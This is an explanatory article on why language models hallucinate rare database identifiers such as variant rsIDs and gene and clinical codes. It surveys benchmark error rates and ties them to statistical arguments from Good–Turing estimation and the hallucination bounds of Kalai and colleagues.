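# Why language models hallucinate about rare identifiers such as variant IDs, and what this means for predictions that rely on their knowledge

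## What is an opaque identifier, and what counts as hallucinating about one?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting it piece by piece, and they answer many factual questions from what they learned in training. Some of those answers are false but read exactly like true ones, an error researchers call hallucination. The problem is acute for the codes that scientific databases give to genes, genetic variants, diseases and papers. A model that has not memorised what a code refers to has almost no basis for an answer, but it will often give one anyway. Biologists and clinicians use these codes every day, so a wrong answer can end up in a diagnosis or a research result.

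An identifier is a string that a database assigns to one item. It is opaque if its characters give no clue to the item, so a person or model has to remember what it refers to or look it up. The difference between opaque and other identifiers is easiest to see in a single variant that has several names.

### One variant and its names

A gene is a stretch of DNA, usually one that encodes a protein. A variant is a difference from a reference DNA sequence at a particular place in the genome. The variant rs34637584 changes one DNA letter in the LRRK2 gene from G to A. As a result, the LRRK2 protein has the amino acid serine at position 2019 instead of the usual glycine.

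The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) runs two databases that describe it. dbSNP catalogues small variants and gives each variant site a number, its rsID. ClinVar collects laboratories' judgements on whether a variant causes disease. In ClinVar's record for this variant, *NM_198578.4(LRRK2):c.6055G>A (p.Gly2019Ser)*, nearly all the laboratories call it pathogenic or likely pathogenic for Parkinson's disease. One of them, Labcorp Genetics, cites estimates that 25% to 42.5% of carriers develop the disease.

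The names below come from that record and from an entry in TogoVar, a Japanese variant database. *ChatTogoVar* (Mitsuhashi, Fujiwara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reproduces the TogoVar entry. HGVS is the notation of the Human Genome Variation Society, and GRCh38 is a version of the human reference genome.

| Form of name | This variant | What a reader can work out from it |
|---|---|---|
| rsID | rs34637584 | Nothing about gene, place or effect |
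| ClinVar accession | VCV000001940 | Nothing about gene, place or effect |
| TogoVar identifier | tgv45580587 | Nothing about gene, place or effect |
| Gene and protein change | LRRK2 Gly2019Ser, or G2019S | The gene, the amino acids and the place in the protein |
| Genomic position | Chromosome 12, 40340400 (GRCh38) | The chromosome and the exact place on it |
| HGVS, coding DNA | NM_198578.4:c.6055G>A | The letter change and its place in the coding sequence |
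| HGVS, genomic DNA | chr12:g.40340400G>A | The letter change and its place on the chromosome |

A reader can work out part of what the HGVS names mean with arithmetic. In c.6055G>A, the number counts letters from the start of the coding sequence, where every three letters form a codon, which specifies one amino acid. The first 2,018 codons take up 6,054 letters, so letter 6,055 is the first letter of codon 2019. The normal amino acid there is glycine, whose codons all begin with GG, so the changed codon begins with AG and can only give serine or arginine. Someone who knows the genetic code and is told that the normal amino acid is glycine can therefore narrow the change to Gly2019Ser or Gly2019Arg without opening a database.

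A genomic position is usable too, if the reader knows which reference genome it belongs to. In GRCh37, the previous version, the same variant is at position 40734202, almost 394,000 letters from its position in GRCh38.

A reader can't work out a variant's position from its rsID. NCBI assigns the number after a researcher submits a variant, and NCBI's *SNP FAQ Archive* (2005) states that the number "does not infer position". The size of the number is at most a weak hint of when the site entered dbSNP, because the database merges duplicates. For example, dbSNP merged rs17216163 into rs717620 when curators found that both referred to the same place. NCBI never reuses a retired number.

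Opaque identifiers are useful because they contain no information that can go out of date. The paper on the genetics platform *MRanalysis* recommends rsIDs for large studies because they stay the same when a new reference genome shifts the coordinates.

Opacity is also a matter of degree, and it can vary within one name. LRRK2 is short for "leucine-rich repeat kinase 2", from which a biochemist can infer a fair amount about the protein. The prefix NM_198578.4, which specifies the gene transcript in the HGVS name, is as opaque as any rsID.

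### Arbitrary facts and facts that follow a pattern

An arbitrary fact can't be inferred from a pattern, so the only way to learn it is to see it. The fact that rs34637584 lies in LRRK2 is arbitrary, because memorising other rsIDs doesn't make it reliably predictable. ClinVar lists more than 3,500 variants within LRRK2, and anyone who knows where the gene starts and ends on chromosome 12 can place all of them in it from their genomic coordinates. Placing them from their rsIDs would require memorising each one separately.

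Tests of language models in biology often mix the two sorts of fact. *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks* (Forero, 2026) tested six free chatbots on a range of routine tasks in January 2025. One task was to give the protein change when the codon GTG becomes ATG. The answer, valine to methionine, follows from a table of 64 codons that genetics textbooks print. Another was to convert gene symbols into the codes of Ensembl, a European genome database, where each pairing has to be learned separately. The chatbots made mistakes on both tasks, so models can get an answer wrong even when it follows from a pattern. In principle, though, a model could have worked out the codon answer from the table, which isn't possible for an Ensembl code.

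*Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* is a purer test of arbitrary facts. It includes questions about which gene each of 100 randomly selected variants belongs to, with no helpful information besides the rsID.

### Knowledge in the weights and text in the prompt

A model can hold an arbitrary fact in one of two places. The first is its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. Developers set most of them during pretraining, when the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. Tokens are the pieces a model splits text into. A common word may be one token, while a string like rs34637584 usually becomes several. The model can't look up the pretraining text later, so if it retains the link between an rsID and its gene, it does so as a tendency to produce the right tokens after that rsID.

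The other place is the prompt, the text that a user or program supplies with the question. The model can read a fact in the prompt and copy it.

In April 2025, Mitsuhashi and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded, for the clinical significance in ClinVar of the Parkinson's variant, rs34637584. Answering from its weights alone, GPT-4o put the variant in the wrong gene, PTEN, and linked it to PTEN hamartoma tumor syndrome. It made similar gene mistakes on other questions in the test. The team's own system, ChatTogoVar, uses the same model but first fetches the variant's database record and adds it to the prompt. ChatTogoVar gave the correct diseases and cited the correct ClinVar entry.

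Users can't always tell which of the two they are getting. VarChat, a tool that summarizes variants (De Paoli, Berardelli and colleagues, 2024), draws on published abstracts when it finds them and otherwise lets the model answer alone. It labels each answer to show which method it used, which general chatbots usually don't do.

### How many variants anyone has written about

A model can learn an arbitrary fact only from text that contains it, and for most variants there is hardly any text. According to Mitsuhashi and colleagues, TogoVar holds over 800 million variants, while PubTator3, a text-mining resource for the biomedical literature, finds about 2 million in publications. The second number is about 0.25% of the first, or one variant in 400.

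That figure depends on what counts as a publication. The US National Library of Medicine (2023) reported that its search engine LitVar 2.0 had indexed about 15 million unique variants by May of that year, because it also covers the supplementary files attached to papers. That is about 1.9% of TogoVar's total. Many supplementary files are long tables that give each variant one row and no discussion, so many of the additional variants have little written about them.

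The denominator is also uncertain, and it keeps growing. NCBI's *About dbSNP Reference (rs) number* gives more than 650 million human records for November 2018. Phan, Zhang and colleagues counted 1.1 billion in *The evolution of dbSNP* (2024), which would lower the two shares to roughly 0.2% and 1.4%.

These percentages don't measure what a given model was trained on. Its pretraining text may include database web pages for variants that no paper mentions, and it may leave out paywalled papers. But the percentages do show that a few variants have a large literature, while people rarely or never mention hundreds of millions of others.

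GPT-4o made its mistake about the Parkinson's variant even though the variant is not in that tail. In ClinVar, a comment from one laboratory, GeneDx, lists more than 120 papers on it. But GeneDx calls the variant G2019S throughout the comment and never gives the rsID. A model's training data may therefore contain many mentions of G2019S but far fewer of the rsID. This case doesn't prove that the difference caused the mistake, but it is a reason to count mentions of the identifier as well as mentions of the variant.

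### Three ways to be wrong about an identifier

Definitions of hallucination vary. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) starts from "plausible yet nonfactual content". *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also includes fluent content that no external evidence supports, which seems to cover a lucky guess. For identifiers, hallucination is best defined more narrowly, as a plausible false statement that a model gives as fact, because the answer can be checked against a database. Under this definition, neither "I don't know" nor a correct guess is a hallucination, though nobody should rely on a guess.

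Cossio also gives a formal definition from computability theory, which treats that last case differently. Let *f*(*s*) be the one correct output for an input *s*, and *h*[*i*](*s*) the model's output after training stage *i*. The model hallucinates if, at every stage *i*, there is some *s* for which *h*[*i*](*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*). If *f* maps each rsID to its gene, answering "I don't know" counts as a failure, just as wrongly answering "PTEN" does. This definition works for proving that no model can be right about everything, but it is of little use to a geneticist, who needs to distinguish an admission of ignorance from a wrong gene.

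False statements about identifiers come in three forms. A fabricated identifier has the right format but does not exist in the database. When Forero asked for the Ensembl code of the human gene ANKS6, ChatGPT returned ENSG00000108779, which has no entry in Ensembl. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* that fabrication is possible because a language model builds a code token by token, whereas an older classifier could only pick from a fixed list.

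A mismatched identifier is real but paired with the wrong item. For the gene ACAT1, Gemini gave a code that belongs to HNRNPD. GPT-4o made the same error in the opposite direction when it was given rs34637584 and answered with the wrong gene, PTEN.

The remaining form is a false statement about a correctly matched identifier. A model might correctly place rs34637584 in LRRK2 and give the change as Gly2019Ser, but then wrongly describe the variant as harmless.

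A fabricated identifier is the easiest of these errors to catch, because a search of the database returns nothing. It can't be caught from its format alone, because Semantic Farm, a registry of identifier formats, defines an rsID as "rs" followed by any number of digits, so every invented number fits. dbSNP has also assigned more than a billion numbers, so an invented one may belong to an unrelated variant, which makes the error a mismatch.

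A mismatch can go unnoticed even when someone looks up the identifier. A reader who doubts the PTEN answer and types rs34637584 into dbSNP will find a real record. PTEN is also a real gene, and PTEN hamartoma tumor syndrome is a real disease of that gene. Only the link between the identifier and the gene is false, and the reader has to open the record and compare the gene to see the error.

The "harmless" answer passes even that comparison, because the gene and the protein change both match the record. The reader has to check the specific claim against the field that covers it. Some fields have no single settled value. The two database records behind the table of names give the variant's frequency in the same large set of sequenced exomes as 0.00053 and 0.00041. A model that answers 0.00053 has not hallucinated, but one that answers 0.0053 has, even though the two numbers look similar.

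Some cases don't fit neatly into any of the three categories. For the mouse gene Adamts17, DeepSeek gave Forero a code that Ensembl had retired. A model could also repeat a human error. In ClinVar, one laboratory's comment on the Parkinson's variant cites it as rs6025, which is the number of a well-known blood-clotting variant. A model that learned this pairing would be wrong even though it repeated its training text faithfully. Forero notes that some researchers prefer the word "confabulation" partly to keep errors learned from training text separate.

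These distinctions change what a study reports. Born and colleagues, who tested models on codes from the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT, count a code as hallucinated only if it is missing from the current US release. Retired codes therefore count as hallucinated, but a valid code for the wrong concept counts as an "alignment error". By that definition, Gemini's answer for ACAT1 would not be a hallucination, and a low hallucination rate may mean only that a model's wrong codes are real ones. The same issue arises with published references. A citation can name a paper that doesn't exist or get the details of a real one wrong, and *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) scores the two errors separately.

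### When a prediction depends on recall

The errors described so far were visible as a wrong gene name or code, but an error can also be hidden in a prediction. A knowledge-dependent prediction is one whose accuracy depends on facts the model recalls about the named items, beyond the data supplied. Suppose a researcher gives a model a table of volunteers, with one column for each rsID and the two DNA letters each person has there, and asks who is most likely to develop Parkinson's disease. The table shows that volunteer 17 has an A and a G at rs34637584, but nothing in it links the A to Parkinson's. If the model recalls that the variant is in LRRK2, a gene linked to the disease, it can rank volunteer 17 near the top. If it places the variant in PTEN, as GPT-4o did, it has no reason to rank volunteer 17 highly, and the researcher can't see the error because the ranking doesn't name the gene.

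## How often do models get variant IDs and other database codes wrong?

A researcher can rely on a ranking like that only if the model usually recalls the facts behind it correctly. For randomly chosen variants, the models that researchers have tested almost never do. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, answering from memory, named the right gene less than 2% of the time. For other kinds of code, published hallucination rates range from near zero to 99%. The rates differ partly because some codes are easier to remember than others and some models remember more, but much of the variation comes from what each team decided to count.

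### Variants

*Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, published in September 2025, covers 16 tasks with 100 questions each. The team collected three answers to every question from each of ten models or model set-ups and scored all 48,000 answers by hand.

In one task, the model must name the chromosome a variant is on from its rsID. This is about as easy as a question about an rsID can get, because there are only 24 possible answers (chromosomes 1 to 22, X and Y). A blind guess would be right about 4% of the time. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o got almost all of the questions wrong, about as many as if it had guessed. In another task, the model must give a gene's symbol from its Ensembl code, and GPT-4o was wrong 99% of the time.

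These are hallucinations in the narrow sense. The scorers counted an answer as a hallucination only if the model had understood the question and still scored zero, and they excluded answers in which the model admitted that it couldn't help. Such admissions were rare for questions about Ensembl codes but common when the task was to match a stretch of DNA to a genome. In one case, Google's Gemini Advanced replied that the DNA sequence was too short to identify the organism.

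In *Boosting GPT models for genomics analysis*, Lu and Cosgun (2025) asked GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 for a variant's gene instead of its chromosome. They drew three random sets of 100 variants from the nearly 2.9 million in ClinVar and gave the models either the rsID or the genomic position. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero, and accepted only exact matches with the gene's name. Both models scored below 2%. The variants weren't especially obscure, since someone had thought each one worth submitting to ClinVar. GPT-4o reached 68% on variants from ten heavily studied genes, but only when it was given the position and not the rsID.

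The other 98% isn't quite a hallucination rate, because the prompt required replies to contain only the gene name. A model that might otherwise have answered "I don't know" had to guess or break that instruction.

Variants that matter for prescribing drugs are much better documented, and models do better on them. Specialists in pharmacogenetics, the study of how genes affect a patient's response to drugs, name versions of a gene (alleles) and define each one by the variants it contains. Keat, Venkatesh and colleagues gave models the names of alleles in *PGxQA* and asked for the rsIDs of the variants that define them. For the allele CFTR F1052V, for example, the right answer is rs150212784. On average, 26% of the rsIDs that GPT-4o gave for an allele were correct, and it found 22% of the rsIDs it should have listed. GPT-4 did equally well, while about 14% of the rsIDs given by Meta's Llama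 3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were correct.

These scores are much higher than 2%, but they come from a small set of alleles that expert committees have written about at length, so they don't apply to variants in general. They are also low for a field in which misidentifying a variant can lead to the wrong dose.

Keat and colleagues also wrote 36 faulty questions, such as a request for the rsIDs that define an allele of QSTG1, a gene that doesn't exist. The models could decline a question by answering "UNKNOWN". GPT-4 and GPT-4o declined about 70% of the faulty questions, but also about 30% of the questions that had an answer. Llama 3 and Gemini declined fewer than 20% of either kind, which suggests that they barely distinguished between them.

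Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at recognizing when none of the offered answers is correct. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions about genes for which the correct choice is "no right answer". Within each model family, larger and newer models tended to pick it more often. Most models did better on such questions about a gene's synonyms than on those about which chromosome it is on.

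### Gene and phenotype codes

The results for gene codes are about as bad as those for variants. The six chatbots that Forero tested averaged 5% accuracy when converting the symbols of 100 human genes into Ensembl codes, the worst result of any task in the study. Most of the wrong codes were real codes for other genes. The chatbots did best at writing a program to plot gene activity, where all six succeeded on the first attempt.

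Forero's table of example errors also shows that researchers can use the word "confabulation" loosely. Alongside invented and mismatched codes, it includes Llama's reply that it had not found a code for the gene SPNS3, which is an abstention and would not have misled anyone.

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a vocabulary of signs and symptoms that clinicians use to describe patients with rare diseases. Each term has a code, such as HP:0001337 for tremor. Most tests of codes like these use a sample, but in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked about all 18,988 terms in their copy of the vocabulary. GPT-4o gave the right code for 8.8% of them and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, for 9.3%. On the 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for parts of a cell, GPT-4o got 17.8% right and Llama 16.7%. As in Lu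 and Cosgun's test, the prompt asked for the code only.

Two models from different companies had such similar results, which suggests that the limit comes from the codes themselves or the text available about them, rather than from a flaw specific to one model.

These figures can depend heavily on which terms are sampled. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, also tested GPT-4o on cell-part terms from the Gene Ontology and reported 35.6%, twice the earlier figure. But they sampled from a list of 1,839 terms instead of 4,023. In Hier and colleagues' data, only about 1,830 of the terms had ever been used to describe a protein, and the models almost never gave the correct codes for the rest. The newer sample probably left out the unused terms. If so, GPT-4o's score doubled because the hardest terms were gone, and it could recall no more codes than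 before.

Accuracy also depends on the direction of the question. Pericharla and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the correct HPO code for a term 8.8% of the time, but the correct term for a code only 0.2% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which required an exact match and so would have marked a correct description in different words as wrong. Even so, 0.2% is very low for a model that, in the same study, gave the correct gene symbol for a protein's name 95.3% of the time.

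### Few hallucinations or many?

Two studies of Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) codes seem to contradict each other. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed 27 published photographs of patients with rare diseases to GPT-4o and asked it for the most obvious HPO terms with their codes. Of the 117 terms it gave, 67 (57%) had the wrong code and 40 (34%) were fabrications that aren't on the HPO website.

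A term can be in both groups, so these counts can't be added to get 107 errors. A smaller Llama model in the same study gave 63 terms, of which 62 had wrong codes and 26 were fabricated, so some terms must have been in both groups. "Fabricated" here refers to the term's name, while a wrong code could be a real code for something else.

Groza, Caufield and colleagues (2024) tested two earlier models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition*. They gave the models 228 scientific abstracts and 454 short notes from physical examinations, and asked for the HPO codes of the abnormalities in each text. They concluded that hallucinations were too few to matter, but they counted a code as a hallucination only if it didn't exist.

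Almost all the codes existed, but most were wrong for the text. Without a list of candidate codes in the prompt, between 31% and 47% of GPT-4's codes matched those experts had assigned, depending on the prompt and the set of texts. Some of the mismatches may have been defensible readings that the experts left out, but others were clearly errors. GPT-4 repeatedly tagged the words "Angelman's syndrome" with the code for poor wound healing, and GPT-3.5 tagged them with the code for decreased body weight. Groza and colleagues acknowledge that such false positives could also count as hallucinations, and say it is difficult to tell false positives from hallucinations.

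The errors also varied from run to run. When the team ran one GPT-4 prompt five times on the same texts, the overall scores barely changed, but all five runs shared only 28% of the incorrect codes, compared with 76% of the correct ones. One run was therefore enough to estimate roughly how often GPT-4 was wrong, but not to predict which mistakes it would make next time.

Another reason so few of the codes were non-existent is that real HPO codes are clustered. According to Hier and colleagues, 34% of the seven-digit HPO codes start with 000. That is about 6,450 of the 10,000 possible numbers with that prefix, so a model that chose among those numbers at random would pick a real code almost two times in three. When a vocabulary's codes are packed this tightly, a low rate of non-existent codes is weak evidence that a model knows any of them.

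### Newer models and clinical codes

The best evidence on newer models comes from hospital records. Born and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 link medical phrases in discharge summaries to SNOMED CT codes. Doctors write these summaries when a patient leaves hospital. The full set has 272 summaries, with 68 in the test portion.

The researchers tested three versions of the task. In the hardest, the model had to find the phrases, give the exact position of each one in the text and supply the codes. In an easier version, it didn't need to give the positions. In the third, it received the phrases and only had to supply the codes. The table gives the share of codes that did not exist, first among all the codes a model produced and then with each distinct code counted once.

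| Model | What the model had to supply | Non-existent, all codes | Non-existent, distinct codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Phrases, positions and codes | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Phrases and codes | 13.6% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Codes only | 14.3% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Phrases, positions and codes | 13.6% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Phrases and codes | 10.9% | 24.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Codes only | 13.6% | 34.5% |
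| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Phrases, positions and codes | 18.8% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Phrases and codes | 17.8% | 34.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Codes only | 19.3% | 52.5% |

Between 11% and 19% of all codes did not exist, but when each distinct code was counted once, the share was between 19% and 55%. The second rate is higher because models repeat real codes more than invented ones. Suppose a model produces ten real codes, used 88 times in total, and six invented codes, used twice each. Then 12% of all codes are non-existent (12 of 100), but 37.5% of distinct codes are (6 of 16).

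The lower rate is the right one for a hospital estimating how many entries in its records would be meaningless. The higher rate better reflects how a model performs outside the few codes it uses constantly. It probably overstates how many concepts the model can't code correctly, though, because the model can produce a different wrong code each time for the same concept.

Nearly all the non-existent SNOMED CT codes broke the format rules. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, calculated from the digits before it so that software can catch typing errors. In the version without positions, 28.3% of GPT-5.2's distinct codes did not exist, including 27.7% that broke the format rules, mostly because of the check digit. HPO codes have no check digit, and the real ones are numbered close together, so similar guesses would often have produced a valid HPO code.

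Some errors are less clear-cut. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with a code from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. For MCV, a standard measurement of red blood cells, it gave a correct LOINC code. It didn't follow the instruction to use SNOMED CT, but it didn't invent a code either. Retired codes are also hard to classify. They should count as hallucinations under the paper's definition, but the rates in the table seem to exclude them. They make up about 4% to 5% of distinct codes in most runs, too many to fit within the 0.6 percentage points between 27.7% and 28.3%.

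Born and colleagues have a commercial interest in these results. They work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system for the same task, and they used that system to re-annotate the test data. They acknowledge that this biases accuracy comparisons in its favour. It matters less for the rates in the table, since anyone can check whether a code exists without using the annotations. However, they also wrote the prompts, which could affect those rates. They report that they tried several prompts and that longer reasoning reduced accuracy, so they had the models write at most a few words of notes before answering.

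KIRI, an open-source system from another team, also produced no non-existent codes, because it can only choose codes from a dictionary. It could still choose the wrong code from that dictionary.

### Invented references in published papers

In all these tests, researchers asked the questions and checked every answer, so the tests don't measure which errors remain in ordinary use, when people decide what to keep. The best data on that concern references to scientific papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

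Zhao and colleagues searched for the title of each reference in two large databases of scholarly papers, and then in Google Scholar if necessary. A missing title doesn't prove that a language model invented the reference, because people misspell titles and databases have gaps. To account for this, they took the fairly stable rate of unmatched references from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 as a baseline, and counted only the later excess as hallucinated. The method gives a reasonable estimate of how many references are fake, but it can't identify which ones.

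By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science and law. The team estimates that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. Most of the affected papers had only a few bad references among many good ones. The researchers also checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85% of the hallucinated references were still there.

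The audit's rates, which are below 2%, measure the share of fake references in the literature and are a poor guide to how reliable a model is. The denominator includes every reference that a human found without help, and authors will have deleted some of the fakes before submitting. In earlier experiments where models were asked directly for references, between 19.9% and 91.4% were hallucinated, according to a summary by Zhao and colleagues.

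The audit's estimate is probably also too low. It checked only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors passes, and so does a real paper that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Google Scholar is another source of error, because the team accepted a missing title as real if several papers cited it. This makes sense for obscure books and reports, but an invented reference would also pass once enough authors had copied it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that exist only because other papers cite them.

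### One set of answers, several error rates

The SNOMED CT study shows how much the definition of an error matters for the same model, questions and answers. For the test in which models received the phrases and only had to supply codes, Born and colleagues reported how many codes did not exist and how many matched the reference annotation. The remaining codes were real but differed from the reference.

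| Model | Code does not exist | Real code, different from the reference | Matches the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 55.9% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 41.1% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 41.9% | 38.8% |

GPT-5.2's hallucination rate could be reported as 14%, as 38% if distinct codes are counted, or as 70% if every code that didn't match is counted. The choice of measure also changes the ranking, since GPT-5.2 looks better than Sonnet on non-existent codes but clearly worse on matches.

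The 70% figure is too high, because the reference annotations come largely from Emtelligent's own software and SNOMED CT often has several acceptable codes. For a sodium reading in one of the summaries, the original annotators chose the code for a blood sodium measurement, while the new annotation uses the code for a serum sodium measurement. A model that agreed with the original annotators would be marked wrong. But the 14% figure is too low, because codes for completely different diseases aren't counted as errors.

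For identifiers, the share of correct answers is usually more informative than the hallucination rate, because a model can't improve it by replacing invented codes with real but wrong ones. It can still mislead if the reference answers are unfair or the prompt doesn't allow the model to abstain. Tests of GPT-4o answering from memory agree fairly well on this measure. The model was right for about 1% of Ensembl codes, under 2% of random ClinVar variants and 9% of HPO terms, and it scored much higher only where the sample favoured well-known items or the answer resembled the question.

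The 2% figure for variants may be out of date. GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models are much newer than GPT-4o, but Born and colleagues tested them on clinical codes, not rsIDs. Opus matched the reference code for 45% of phrases, but those phrases came from ordinary hospital notes, which often mention the same common conditions and blood tests. A random sample of rsIDs would contain very few variants that are written about as often.

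## Why does training push models to guess facts seen only once?

Language models often name a gene for a variant even when they have read too little about it to know the right one. Part of the explanation is statistical and starts in pretraining, when developers adjust a model to give high probability to text like its training text. New text of the same kind would contain some facts missing from the training text. A model that imitates such text well will therefore also make statements about variants it has never read about, and it can only guess at the details.

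How often this happens depends on how many facts the training text left out. Nobody can count those directly, but the number of facts that appear exactly once gives a good estimate.

### Estimating what the training text left out

The method, Good–Turing estimation, goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good published it in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be something new by dividing the number of items seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

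Suppose a tiny training text contains ten statements about which gene a variant is in.

| Variant | Statements giving its gene |
|---|---|
| rs34637584 | 4 |
| rs6025 | 3 |
| Variant A | 1 |
| Variant B | 1 |
| Variant C | 1 |

Three of the ten statements give a fact that appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 30%. The estimated chance that an eleventh statement from the same source would be about a new variant is also 30%.

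To see why, we can cover up one of the ten statements at random. The other nine will lack its fact only if it is about A, B or C, which happens three times in ten. With ten statements this is a rough guide, but the error shrinks approximately as one over the square root of the number of statements.

The singleton rate is a share of statements, which is easy to confuse with a share of distinct facts. In the table, three of the five distinct facts, or 60%, are singletons.

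Suppose a model learns from these ten statements and then writes its own. If its output resembles the source, about 30% of its statements will be about variants outside the table. The model can only guess which genes those variants belong to, and humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so nearly all of those guesses will be wrong and the model's hallucination rate will be close to 30%.

These errors concern variants absent from the training data. The model may have memorised A, B and C perfectly. In this argument, the facts that appear once merely indicate how much the data is missing. Whether real models also forget those facts is a separate question.

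### Kalai and Vempala's bound

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. In its simplest form, the following holds for at least 99% of the training sets that a source could produce:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

- The hallucination rate is the share of false statements in what the model writes without a prompt.
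- The singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact estimate, is the share of the *n* training statements whose fact appears exactly once.
- Miscalibration is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of real text.
- The next term compares the number of true statements with the number of plausible false ones. With one correct gene per rsID and about 20,000 wrong ones, it comes to 1.5 percentage points.
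- The last term allows for luck in which statements ended up in the training text. For the ten statements above it is 2.2, so the bound proves nothing about them. For a billion statements it is about 0.0002.

A model is usually called calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. For example, it rains on 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala adapt this idea to writing. They group all possible statements so that those in a group have similar probabilities under the model, and call the model calibrated if it assigns each statement the average probability that statements in its group have in real text.

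This is a weak requirement. In the example, a model could give each of the five known facts a probability of 14% and divide the remaining 30% equally among all unseen statements. It would still be nearly calibrated, even though one variant comes up four times as often as another. Kalai and Vempala show that the bound can't be much higher, because a model built like this hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate.

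The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text has no errors, and that documents are independent draws from a fixed source. Its most important assumption is regularity, meaning that given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala also prove versions that relax regularity somewhat. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, obtain a similar bound from weaker assumptions, but it is looser by a factor of 1/(*K* + 1), where *K* comes from their assumption that true statements are sparse.

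The bound does not explain some well-known hallucinations, such as invented references. Published papers are listed in many bibliographies, CVs and indexes, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical need for models to invent references, and suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible. This makes the invented references that Zhao and colleagues found in published papers poor evidence that training pushes models to guess facts seen only once.

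### From judging statements to producing them

The 2024 theorem doesn't cover prompts or the answer "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) adds both. It compares producing true statements with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

The judging task uses a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem then links the two error rates:

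error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The judge can mistakenly accept a false statement or reject a true one. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement more than the threshold probability, and so produces it at least that often. If it rejects a true statement, the model gives that statement too little probability. Because probabilities add up to one, the missing probability must go to false statements, apart from the two corrections. Both kinds of mistake therefore lead to false output. The factor of 2 arises because each kind can occur on only half of the mixture.

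The first correction covers valid statements that fall below the threshold. The second, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration that compares the total probability the model gives the statements it accepts with their share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the total is too high or too low, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the training loss.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from the possible ones. No judge can then do better than chance on a question missing from the training text. With *N* training examples, the result, again with at least 99% probability, is:

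error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Birthdays are the standard example. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Two corrections lower this minimum. The first reflects the 364 wrong dates possible for each person and subtracts roughly half a percentage point. The second depends on the number of training examples. With a billion examples, it subtracts another half point, leaving a guaranteed minimum of 19% for a calibrated model. With only a million, the guaranteed minimum would be below 8%.

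Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Do the assumptions hold for rsIDs?

The assumption that answers are arbitrary fits rsIDs well, because the digits don't indicate the gene. The fit isn't exact, because genes differ in size and in how thoroughly researchers have studied them. Some genes are therefore the correct answer more often than others, and a model that always guessed heavily studied genes would do somewhat better than one that picked at random.

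The strength of the bound also depends on the question. The table shows how much the term for wrong answers subtracts from the singleton rate.

| Question | Wrong answers | Deduction, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Which gene is this rsID in? | About 20,000 | 0.01 |
| What is this person's birthday? | 364 | 0.5 |
| Which chromosome is this rsID on? | 23 | 8.7 |
| Is this variant harmful or harmless? | 1 | 200 |

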